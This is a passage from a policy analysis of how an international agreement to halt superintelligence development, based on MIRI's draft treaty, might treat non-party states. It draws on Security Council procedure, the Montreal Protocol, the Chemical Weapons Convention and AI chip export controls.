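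Resolution 2231 endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, lifted the UN sanctions and set up an unusual procedure for restoring them. Any country in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief got only four votes in favour, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

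The procedure kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but both called the restoration legally void. If they refuse to apply the sanctions, Iran can keep trading with two of its most important partners. The wars of 2025 and 2026 make it hard to isolate the effect of the sanctions, but more than a year after their return, the sanctions had clearly not persuaded Iran to let inspectors back into its enrichment sites.

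### A "1540 for AI"

Resolution 1540 already applies to AI in one narrow way. It bars states from knowingly helping terrorists develop a biological weapon, whether by giving them equipment or an AI model trained for the purpose. The resolution does not address superintelligence as a danger in itself, but a new resolution on that subject might use the same structure.

| Element | Resolution 1540 | A version for AI | Main difficulty |
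|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to the peace | Spread of weapons of mass destruction | Development of AI that its makers could not control | Governments disagree about the danger |
| Duty not to help | No support for non-state actors seeking the weapons | No chips, money or data centres for training above a set limit | Harmless AI work uses the same goods |
| National laws | Private possession and trafficking become crimes | Training above the limit and releasing dangerous weights become crimes | A government might exempt its own project |
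| Controls | Accounting, protection, border and export checks | A chip register, security for weights, end-user checks | Model weights can cross a border as a file |
| Monitoring | States report on themselves | Inspectors visit data centres | Holdouts accepted 1540 partly because it had no inspections |
| Enforcement | A new decision of the Council | The same | The veto |

The finding of a threat would be the easiest part to write. The Council has wide discretion under Article 39, and a threat need not involve weapons or a hostile government. In 2014 the Council described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security, though it did not invoke Chapter VII. The Council could also make the finding well before agreeing on any duties. Its members declared in 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat, twelve years before Resolution 1540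 imposed duties on states.

The duties in Resolution 1540 would be harder to adapt to AI. A holdout could exempt its best developer by licensing it, since the company could then claim to be acting under the lawful authority of a state. This loophole weakens the focus on non-state actors, which otherwise seems to suit AI better than it suited nuclear weapons because private companies build most of the leading models. To close it, an AI resolution would have to forbid the training itself, whoever carried it out. That would order governments to give up a capability, and India and Pakistan accepted Resolution 1540 because it contained no such order.

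A fixed limit on training compute would also go out of date as methods improved. The Council could let a committee revise it, much as its sanctions committees keep lists of banned goods. But those committees usually work by consensus, so any of the fifteen members could block a change, including an elected member that had refused to join the treaty.

Self-reporting would be far too slow. MIRI roughly estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a halted American industry in about six months, which is how long Resolution 1540 gave states to submit their first report. The Council has occasionally forced inspections on an unwilling government, as in 1991, when it ordered Iraq in Resolution 687 to give up its weapons of mass destruction and admit inspectors. But Iraq had just lost a war, and it still obstructed the inspectors for years.

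A Council order has a large advantage over a treaty because it binds every state at once, without ratification. If a serious AI accident frightened the permanent members as the September 11 attacks did, they could make rules for the whole world within weeks. The rules would probably be crude, and governments would need months or years to put them into practice.

### Whom the veto protects

The United States and China lead the world in AI, and each can veto any Security Council order. Either can also use its veto to protect a friendly state, as Russia and China did for North Korea in 2022. A holdout that ran American-owned data centres, or bought its chips from China, might hope for similar protection. The Council's orders would therefore be most reliable against countries without a powerful backer, which are also the least likely to have enough chips.

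Even a modest draft resolution can fail. In April 2024 Russia vetoed one that affirmed the duty of states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which Russia had accepted decades earlier in the Outer Space Treaty. The draft also urged states not to develop weapons for that purpose. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained.

If the United States and China had already agreed on an AI treaty, they could ask the Council to extend the treaty's main rules to every other state, as Resolution 1373 did with the rules on terrorist financing. This would work only if Russia, Britain and France did not veto it. The resolution could also borrow the procedure used against Iran, so that penalties began automatically after a violation unless the Council voted to stop them. Russia and China accepted that procedure for Iran in 2015, but a permanent member would be unlikely to approve a version that could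 one day apply to its own companies.

### The Council's debates on AI

The Council first met on AI on 18 July 2023. A photograph published with GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution* shows Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, addressing that meeting by video link. China warned against letting AI become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it for censorship or repression. In December 2024, Secretary-General António Guterres urged the Council to set international guardrails and said that every moment of delay increased the risk, according to Global Issues' *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024).

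American opposition has since hardened. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI at a Council meeting in September 2025.

On 23 September 2026 the Council heard briefings from the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he asked for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and a way to report serious incidents across borders. Altman called for international cooperation and said that laboratories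 in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Neither is reported to have asked the Council to use Chapter VII.

The speakers also disagreed about what any rules should restrict. Delangue supported openly published models because people defending against cyber-attacks rely on them, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). An order to keep the weights of powerful models secret would prohibit publishing some of these models.

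Governments were no closer to agreement. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and the French foreign minister wanted an international framework. Kratsios again opposed a global regulator and proposed that countries share good practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The same report describes talks between Washington and Beijing about notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Such a channel would not require a Council vote or bind any third country.

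No government appears to have proposed a binding Council resolution against superintelligence. Some states want a UN institution for AI, but that is a different and slower project. Even campaigners have mostly pursued other routes. The day after the briefing, Anthony Aguirre published a list of demands in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), all addressed to national governments. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development. One demand was that countries bar companies from their markets if they cannot meet basic safety requirements, which a government can do without asking the Council.

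## Trade bans on non-parties in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

Two treaties require their members to restrict trade with states that have not joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member has joined it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and only four states remain outside it. The trade restrictions gave governments a commercial reason to join both treaties, though most had other reasons.

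### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

The protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. Its supporters credit it with preventing hundreds of millions of skin cancer cases, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

UNEP's *Article 4*, the amended text published by the UN Environment Programme, sets the rules on trade with non-parties. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties from 1 January 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1 January 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those from non-parties, so a country that stayed out could lose foreign customers for its refrigerators as well as its supply of CFCs. Members may not subsidise or insure exports of equipment that would help non-parties make the chemicals,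 but they may sell non-parties technology for recycling or replacing them. The original 1987 wording, which UNEP also publishes, was weaker because it barred only developing-country members from exporting to non-parties.

Two further clauses of the ozone treaty would suit an AI treaty. The first lets members exempt a non-party from the bans on trade in the chemicals and listed products if they find that it fully complies with the limits and has reported its data. An AI treaty would need a similar exemption for Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips but which most governments do not recognise as a state. The second treats a member that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical. Members can therefore tighten the treaty without letting reluctant governments keep their trading rights under the old terms.

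The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to meet its limits, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid their costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India had refused to join in 1987. The fund's first budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to follow if those two joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

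*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic study of the protocol, argues that the grace period made the agreement less stable and that developing countries could have bargained for more money than they got. Membership still became universal in 2009. The protocol had started with 46 signatories, but the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* points out that the early members included all the major producers.

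### The tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett published a model in 2016 of how a trade ban changes the decision to join. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides, gives the payoffs to a country when z others have already joined:

joining = bY(z + 1) − g(N − z − 1)

staying out = bYz + Y − gz

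Here N is the number of countries and Y is what a country saves by staying out. Each country that joins brings a benefit of bY to every country, including itself. The ban ends trade between members and non-members, and g is the value of trade with one partner. Joining pays more once

z > (N − 1)/2 + (1 − b)Y/(2g)

Suppose there are ten countries and giving up CFCs costs each of them 10. Each country that gives them up benefits every country by 2, and trade with each partner is also worth 2. The threshold is then 6.5 other members, so a country gains by joining once seven others have.

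| Others already in | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | −16 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | −4 | 10 |
| 6 | 14 | 22 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 16 | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| 9 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 10 |

Without a ban, a country is always better off by 8 if it stays out, because it still benefits from the others' restraint. With the ban, full membership is stable, because a country that left would drop from 20 to 10. But having no members is also stable, because the first country to join would lose its trade with the other nine. The ban therefore cannot get a treaty started. The Montreal negotiators dealt with this by providing that the treaty would not take effect until at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

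The ban must also take away enough trade to make joining worthwhile. In this example, if trade with each partner were worth less than about 0.9, a country would stay out even after all the others had joined. A country with much more to give up would also stay out. If it would lose 30 by joining, while the others lose 10, it gets 30 outside the treaty and only 20 inside when everyone else is a member. A government that expected great wealth or military power from superintelligence might be in that position, and a ban of this size would not persuade it to join.

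### Why members would carry out the threat

Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat of one is hard to believe. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because of leakage, the tendency of production to move to countries without limits. A member that kept buying CFCs from non-parties would lose its own industry to them with no benefit to the ozone layer, whereas a ban protected both.

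By contrast, the threat of trade penalties under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, was weak because carrying it out would also hurt other members. Members could suspend a country that missed its emissions target from the market in emission permits. Barrett (2009) explains in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that shutting out a big buyer would cut the sellers' revenue, and shutting out a big seller would raise prices for the buyers.

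In his account, Montreal's sanctions were so credible that members never had to use them. That oversimplifies a little, because the import ban became binding in January 1990, when China and India were both still outside the treaty. The fund also makes it hard to tell how much the threat achieved alone. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 environmental treaties, finds that those that restrict economic activity are later amended more often. This fits the idea that such rules keep a treaty growing, but it is weaker evidence that they cause the growth, since governments may write them into treaties they already take seriously.

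Letting each government decide for itself whether to link trade to a treaty is riskier than writing a trade ban into the treaty. In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) find that even in the best case, separate decisions lead to a coordination game with an unreliable outcome, because each country wants to impose the ban only if enough others do. A treaty rule reduces the doubt about whether they will.

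Ozone depletion was also an unusually easy problem. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that people could readily understand, strong scientific agreement, workable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Rabe (2026) also describes a deeply divided cooling industry in which some large American firms were already patenting CFC replacements and expected the treaty to speed up their sales. Under an AI treaty that halted the most advanced training, chip makers would have no comparable replacement to sell, unless there was enough demand for chips built only to run existing models.

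Even the ozone treaty has had violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that all members had agreed to stop making by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. The following year they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. They discovered the rise by measuring gases in the air, a method that would not detect a secret AI training run.

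### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, partly according to how much ordinary industry uses them.

| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin and mustard gas | Forbidden |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Forbidden since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Allowed with a certificate |

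Schedule 1 chemicals have hardly any peaceful uses. *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, says each member may hold at most one tonne of them. The ban on selling them to countries outside the treaty therefore costs legitimate companies very little. The restrictions on Schedule 2 chemicals affect more businesses, because a manufacturer outside the treaty must do without those chemicals or find a supplier that is also outside.

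Companies trade Schedule 3 chemicals in much larger quantities than chemicals on the other two lists. According to the treaty text at Acts Online, a non-party that wants them must certify that it will use them only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on, and must name the final users. Negotiators left room for stricter rules. In a 2001 decision, OPCW members noted that such rules could encourage more states to join, and reminded one another to demand the certificates. They never agreed on a full ban. Because the trade was so large, a ban would have hurt the members' own exporters.

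The trade rules mattered in the United States, which had helped write the chemical weapons treaty but had still not ratified it in early 1997. If it stayed out, its own companies would face the limits on trade with non-parties. The American chemical industry warned that this could cost up to $600 million a year in exports, though opponents of the treaty thought the figure was exaggerated. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's foreign sales, but the possible loss led a large industry to support a treaty that would bring inspectors into its plants. Fear of losing influence over the new inspectorate also helped the treaty's case, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect.

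The convention now has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Egypt links its refusal to Israel staying outside the NPT. South Korea's government believes that North Korea has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. After more than twenty-five years, the trade limits have not changed Egypt's or North Korea's policy. They seem to work much better on governments that care mainly about commerce than on those that think the weapons protect them.

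### Syria joins and keeps attacking

Syria had also stayed outside, with a stockpile meant partly to deter Israel. On 21 August 2013, during its civil war, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The United States blamed the government and prepared to bomb Syria. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria applied to join the convention on 14 September. A few weeks of military threats persuaded Syria to join after sixteen years of trade restrictions had failed to, although Russia's pressure on its ally and the offer of a way to avoid the strikes also helped.

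Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries helped to remove and destroy them, so most could never be used again. But OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had kept attacking people with chlorine and sarin. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, and chlorine killed 43 in Douma a year later. The convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but does not list it in its schedules, because water treatment and industry depend on it.

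In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW, a mild penalty for a government that had already survived American missile strikes over both attacks. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW then said there might be more than 100 sites linked to the programme. Assad's government had declared 26. Syria's accession had brought the treaty closer to universal membership, even though Syria hid part of its programme for a decade.

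### Whether the method would work with AI chips

A trade ban is most likely to bring in outsiders when members control something outsiders need and cannot make themselves, and when members gain by enforcing the ban. MIRI's draft would deny AI chips to non-parties, and recent American export controls give some idea of how well that might work.

If the countries in the chip supply chain joined an AI treaty, its members would control the chips that almost every AI developer wants. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which accepted security and reporting conditions in return. Neither country can make such chips. For states like these, a ban on chip sales to non-parties could be as strong a reason to join as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban was. Even China still depended on foreign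 chips in 2025. That August the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

China is also the country most likely to replace what it cannot buy, though estimates of its progress differ. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, still expected Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. He estimated that its output would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and only 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire favours export controls, but his explanation is plausible, since Chinese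 factories lack the best chipmaking machines, which only ASML sells. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of one. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

A holdout with even a small share of the world's chips may have too many, since one dangerous system could defeat the treaty's purpose. Linked together and running at 40 per cent of full speed, 200,000 of Huawei's 2025 chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours. A trade ban could therefore leave China much weaker in AI but still able to exceed the limit.

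Enforcement is the weakest part of the comparison. Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in the financial year to January 2025, about 13 per cent of its revenue, so refusing to sell there is more like shutting a large buyer out of Kyoto's permit market than like banning imported CFCs. American policy has wavered accordingly, and the government has found a way to profit from relaxing the ban. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell China Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share, and the next month the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider those sales case by case.

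China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics and weapons makers need. Three weeks later the two governments agreed a truce in which China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Barrett had warned that threats tend to become less credible as they become more severe, and that blunt trade restrictions can start a trade war. But these disputes were over commercial advantage and military power. If governments came to believe that superintelligence could kill their own citizens, they would have a much stronger reason to accept the economic damage.

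Chinese officials have encouraged companies to do without American chips. In September 2025 they reportedly told the largest technology firms to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls help his Chinese competitors by giving them a captive market. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls began. But if he is even partly right, a ban that does not quickly bring a holdout into the treaty will have less effect each year, as happened with the nuclear suppliers' boycott of India.

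### Whether it would work with AI services

Denying a holdout access to AI services, where the developer runs the model and customers use it over the internet, is easier but probably less effective. OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere. But Chinese users had alternatives such as R1, a model whose weights DeepSeek had published in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone use them. As long as good models are free to download, even a small country with no AI industry can do without a foreign company's service if it has chips to run the models.

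Refusing to buy AI services from a holdout comes closer to Montreal's import ban. It would protect members' companies from competitors that ignored the treaty, giving members a reason to enforce it. It would also cut the income that pays for the holdout's research. Italy ordered DeepSeek's app off its market in January 2025 over privacy, which shows a government can act quickly. But blocking an app does not remove published weights, and Microsoft was offering DeepSeek's R1 model from its own data centres within days of its release.

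The Montreal Protocol's negotiators faced a similar problem when they considered banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Experts judged this impractical, Barrett reports, and the parties never adopted it. Customs officers would find it at least as hard to tell which imported software was written partly with a holdout's AI.

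## MIRI's draft agreement and its rules for non-parties

The Montreal Protocol's members relied on trade and money to bring in outsiders. MIRI's plan for AI would add intelligence gathering, a ban on research and, as a last resort, military force. MIRI has published two texts, which have nearly the same wording on non-parties but put different governments in charge.

The earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty's drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues published the later text, an agreement, in November 2025 and a shorter version in conference proceedings in July 2026.

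| | Book's draft treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body |
| Governing council | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China, who may add others |
| Council decisions | Usually by majority | By consensus |
| Amendments | Any party can block one | The council's consensus is enough |
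| Regular budget | All parties contribute | Council members pay |
| Restricted research | Any improvement in frontier methods, and all AI research outside machine learning | Research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |

The November agreement would be easier for a small country to join, but the country would have to accept that Washington and Beijing could change its obligations without its consent. India refused to join the NPT and complained that it divided countries into haves and have-nots. It could make a similar complaint about this agreement. Scher and colleagues leave the council's final membership to negotiation and expect powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their interests.

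### What members owe each other

Article I of both texts forbids parties to build superintelligence. It also requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent its development in non-party states, a duty with no equivalent in the NPT. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that a party need not enforce the ban on outsiders itself. A party could therefore stay neutral while another sabotaged a holdout's data centre, but it probably could not help the holdout defend it.

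Article I also allows only parties to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined, so members would have to enforce this rule by withholding the chips from non-parties.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales to non-parties of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members could sell non-parties other advanced chips only if the agency authorised and tracked the sale. Both texts define an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, which manufacturers reached around 2011. That definition would apparently include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so the agency would have to track an enormous trade that has little to do with superintelligence.

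Denial could work because AI chips depend so heavily on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 per cent. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market. A holdout that wanted its own supply would have to reproduce every one of these steps, so the coalition could block it by controlling any one of them. Chinese companies are trying to reproduce them all, which is one reason the plan needs China as a member.

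Taiwan might never be able to join as a state, and Article VI would then create a presumption against selling it ASML's chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China, which claims the island, would have to accept a similar arrangement for chips.

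Non-parties could still rent chips in members' data centres, where monitors would watch for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues note that members could also end these rentals, or stop outsiders from using AI models over the internet. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research just by being run. If newer models can, an outsider might do dangerous research by running them on rented chips without training anything, which monitors would find much harder to detect.

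### What the thresholds mean for an outsider

Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents partly because few individuals own that many and smaller clusters are harder to find. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50 per cent utilisation. On those assumptions, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which monitoring begins.

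By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban, and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can take back those weights, so both texts cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP.

None of these limits legally binds a non-party. But under Article II, members must assume that development over the training limits without the agency's authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence, which both texts define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members may use force in response to such an attempt. If members applied this assumption to non-parties, they would treat the training of another model as large as DeepSeek-R1 as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the model was for.

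### Research abroad and intelligence

Article VIII forbids parties to assist, encourage or share prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government must stop the part that happens on its territory.

MIRI wants the ban to apply to people abroad, so that a scientist who moved to a holdout to continue prohibited work would risk arrest. Governments would need laws that applied to their citizens overseas, and the holdout could refuse to extradite them. Those laws would not cover the holdout's own scientists unless they travelled. Few people are involved, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. MIRI would also pay former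 AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. The International Science and Technology Center, which began in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, is a precedent.

Under Article X, members are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries. Scher and colleagues considered an obligation unnecessary because any government that feared superintelligence would want to watch whoever could build it. Small countries without satellites would depend on what larger ones chose to share.

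Members promise not to hide facilities from each other's satellites, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the council orders a challenge inspection. A holdout has accepted neither obligation, so the council can only ask it for information. Whistleblowers may be more useful. Article X requires members to offer asylum and help with safe travel to anyone who reports work that poses a serious risk of human extinction, and to their families. An engineer in a holdout could use these protections to defect with evidence.

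### Sanctions, then Protective Actions

Article XII applies when a member has credible evidence that any state or other actor is working towards superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to. Except in emergencies, the member should first try trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The member may then take Protective Actions, which include hacking the project, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force.

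The member does not need permission beforehand. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical. It must also publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

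Many treaties leave such rules unwritten, but Scher and colleagues wrote theirs down because they think an explicit threat deters better and written rules can restrain misuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and Operation Desert Fox, a bombing campaign in 1998 after Iraq obstructed UN inspectors. But inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years after Desert Fox, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 strikes. Scher and colleagues warn that a precedent shows only that governments can take such a step, not that it will work.

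### Leaving the agreement

A member may leave after 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year it must help the agency confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, including by handing over or permanently disabling its chipmaking equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip limit. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions.

A state that was leaving the agreement in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

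The exit rule might also discourage the countries whose membership matters most. A country with 100,000 AI chips would have to give them up if it joined and later left, but could try to keep them if it never joined. Joining would make sense only if it expected to stay or feared what members might do to it as an outsider.

### The case for partial membership

MIRI would like the agreement to have at least as many members as the NPT, but thinks it could work with fewer. Its argument depends on the United States, China and the main chip suppliers joining. Countries outside it could then neither buy nor make advanced chips in large numbers, and the chips they already had would gradually break or become obsolete. These countries could not train leading models in a reasonable time, or run existing ones cheaply enough to compete. The few dangerous projects that remained would be easier to watch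 and, if necessary, to stop.

This reasoning does not work for an outsider that already has a large number of chips, and MIRI calls it vital that such countries join. It expects most of them to join because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

MIRI's draft agreement would offer new members supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Poorer countries would also get technical help, and wealthier members would share the cost of monitoring. Joining would let a country own AI chips without provoking a response from the others. But supervised computing is a weak inducement if outsiders can rent monitored chips, so members would have to rent only to each other to make it attractive.

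The argument about ageing chips is also weaker than it looks. Suppose that each year a holdout loses a fifth of its chips but halves the compute it needs for a given capability. Its effective capacity grows by 60 per cent a year, because 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. At that rate of progress, its capacity would shrink only if it lost more than half its chips each year.

MIRI admits that non-parties could undermine the agreement in several ways. It also warns that a partial halt restrains the most cautious countries while reckless ones continue, and that increasingly invasive measures against the reckless countries could then be needed.

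| Danger that MIRI concedes | Main response | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A member secretly moves research to a non-party | Ban on supporting the research anywhere, interviews with researchers | The non-party need not admit inspectors |
| Researchers emigrate | Threat of arrest, paid work at home | A few emigrants may be enough |
| Outsiders develop better algorithms | Lower limits on training and chips | The lower limits bind only members |
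| Members leave to join a race | Sabotage of the outside project, removal of the leaver's chips | The leaver may keep its chips |

### A holdout with 5,000 chips

A country without nuclear weapons might buy 5,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement took effect and then refuse to join. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost about $156 million. They would draw 3.5 megawatts before cooling, as much as a medium-sized factory might use.

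Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents but are unsure about one with 1,000, so satellites might miss a smaller one. Sales records would be a better source, unless the country had bought its chips from smugglers.

Once members had found the chips, they would invite the country to join. If it joined, it could keep its data centre and go on running existing models there under supervision. Under the November agreement, it would owe nothing to the regular budget. In return, it would have to give up training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and have American and Chinese inspectors approve any run above 10²² FLOP.

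If the country refused, members would stop selling it chips, shut its AI services out of their markets and perhaps impose wider sanctions. But it would already have enough chips to exceed the limit.

At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of full speed, the chips would perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 5.8 days. Under Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions, they would get there in 2.3 days. Sanctions would hardly have begun by then. Even a member would have five days to explain itself if another member questioned its conduct.

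One run of that size would probably not be catastrophic, but the country could go on to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three to eight weeks. According to MIRI, about 30 models had exceeded that level by 2025. Reaching 10²⁶ would take eight to nineteen months. Sanctions and negotiation would have to succeed in that time, and better algorithms would shorten it.

Members would also struggle to find out what the chips were being used for. The agreement's best methods for telling training from ordinary use, such as cameras, inspectors and limits on the connections between chips, require access to the building. Neither text defines "credible evidence", so each government would have to decide how much suspicion justified an attack.

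If the coalition decided to act, it might start with a cyberattack, which could ruin a training run without killing anyone. An air strike would be more certain to work if the chips were all in one building. The holdout could guard against a strike by splitting its chips among a hundred sites of 50 each, a size that Scher and colleagues think could be quite difficult to find. Training across distant sites is slower, and their draft agreement would ban research into making it faster, but the holdout could do that research itself. If training had already finished, destroying the chips would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. The coalition's task would have been much easier before the country bought the chips.

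### Who would judge an attack

A government could use Article XII to cripple a rival's AI industry and call it self-defence. The assumption about unauthorised training would make this easier, because the attacker would not have to prove what the model was for. The public statement and the council's review are meant to prevent this abuse. But under the November agreement the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself. In the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the council's fifteen members could find against either country and report it to all the parties, though punishing a superpower would still be difficult.

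Scher and colleagues argue that frightened governments will act whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that written limits may restrain them. This is a good reason to have limits, but it does not justify making the other members promise not to retaliate, because that promise would remove a threat that now helps discourage an attack.

### The UN Charter

Article XII bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Most governments reject that argument for attacks on dangers that are still distant. The two texts require only that the other country's AI work be imminent, and that work could begin years before it harmed anyone.

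Members could perhaps consent in advance to action on their own territory, but not on a non-party's. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives a state's Charter duties priority over its duties under any other treaty. An appeal to the Security Council, one of the steps members should try first, could solve the legal problem if no permanent member used its veto.

MIRI replies that superintelligence could do damage too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to wait. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but governments would have to accept it widely before the law changed. Those that doubted the danger would probably see a Protective Action as an ordinary act of aggression.

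### Holdouts with nuclear weapons

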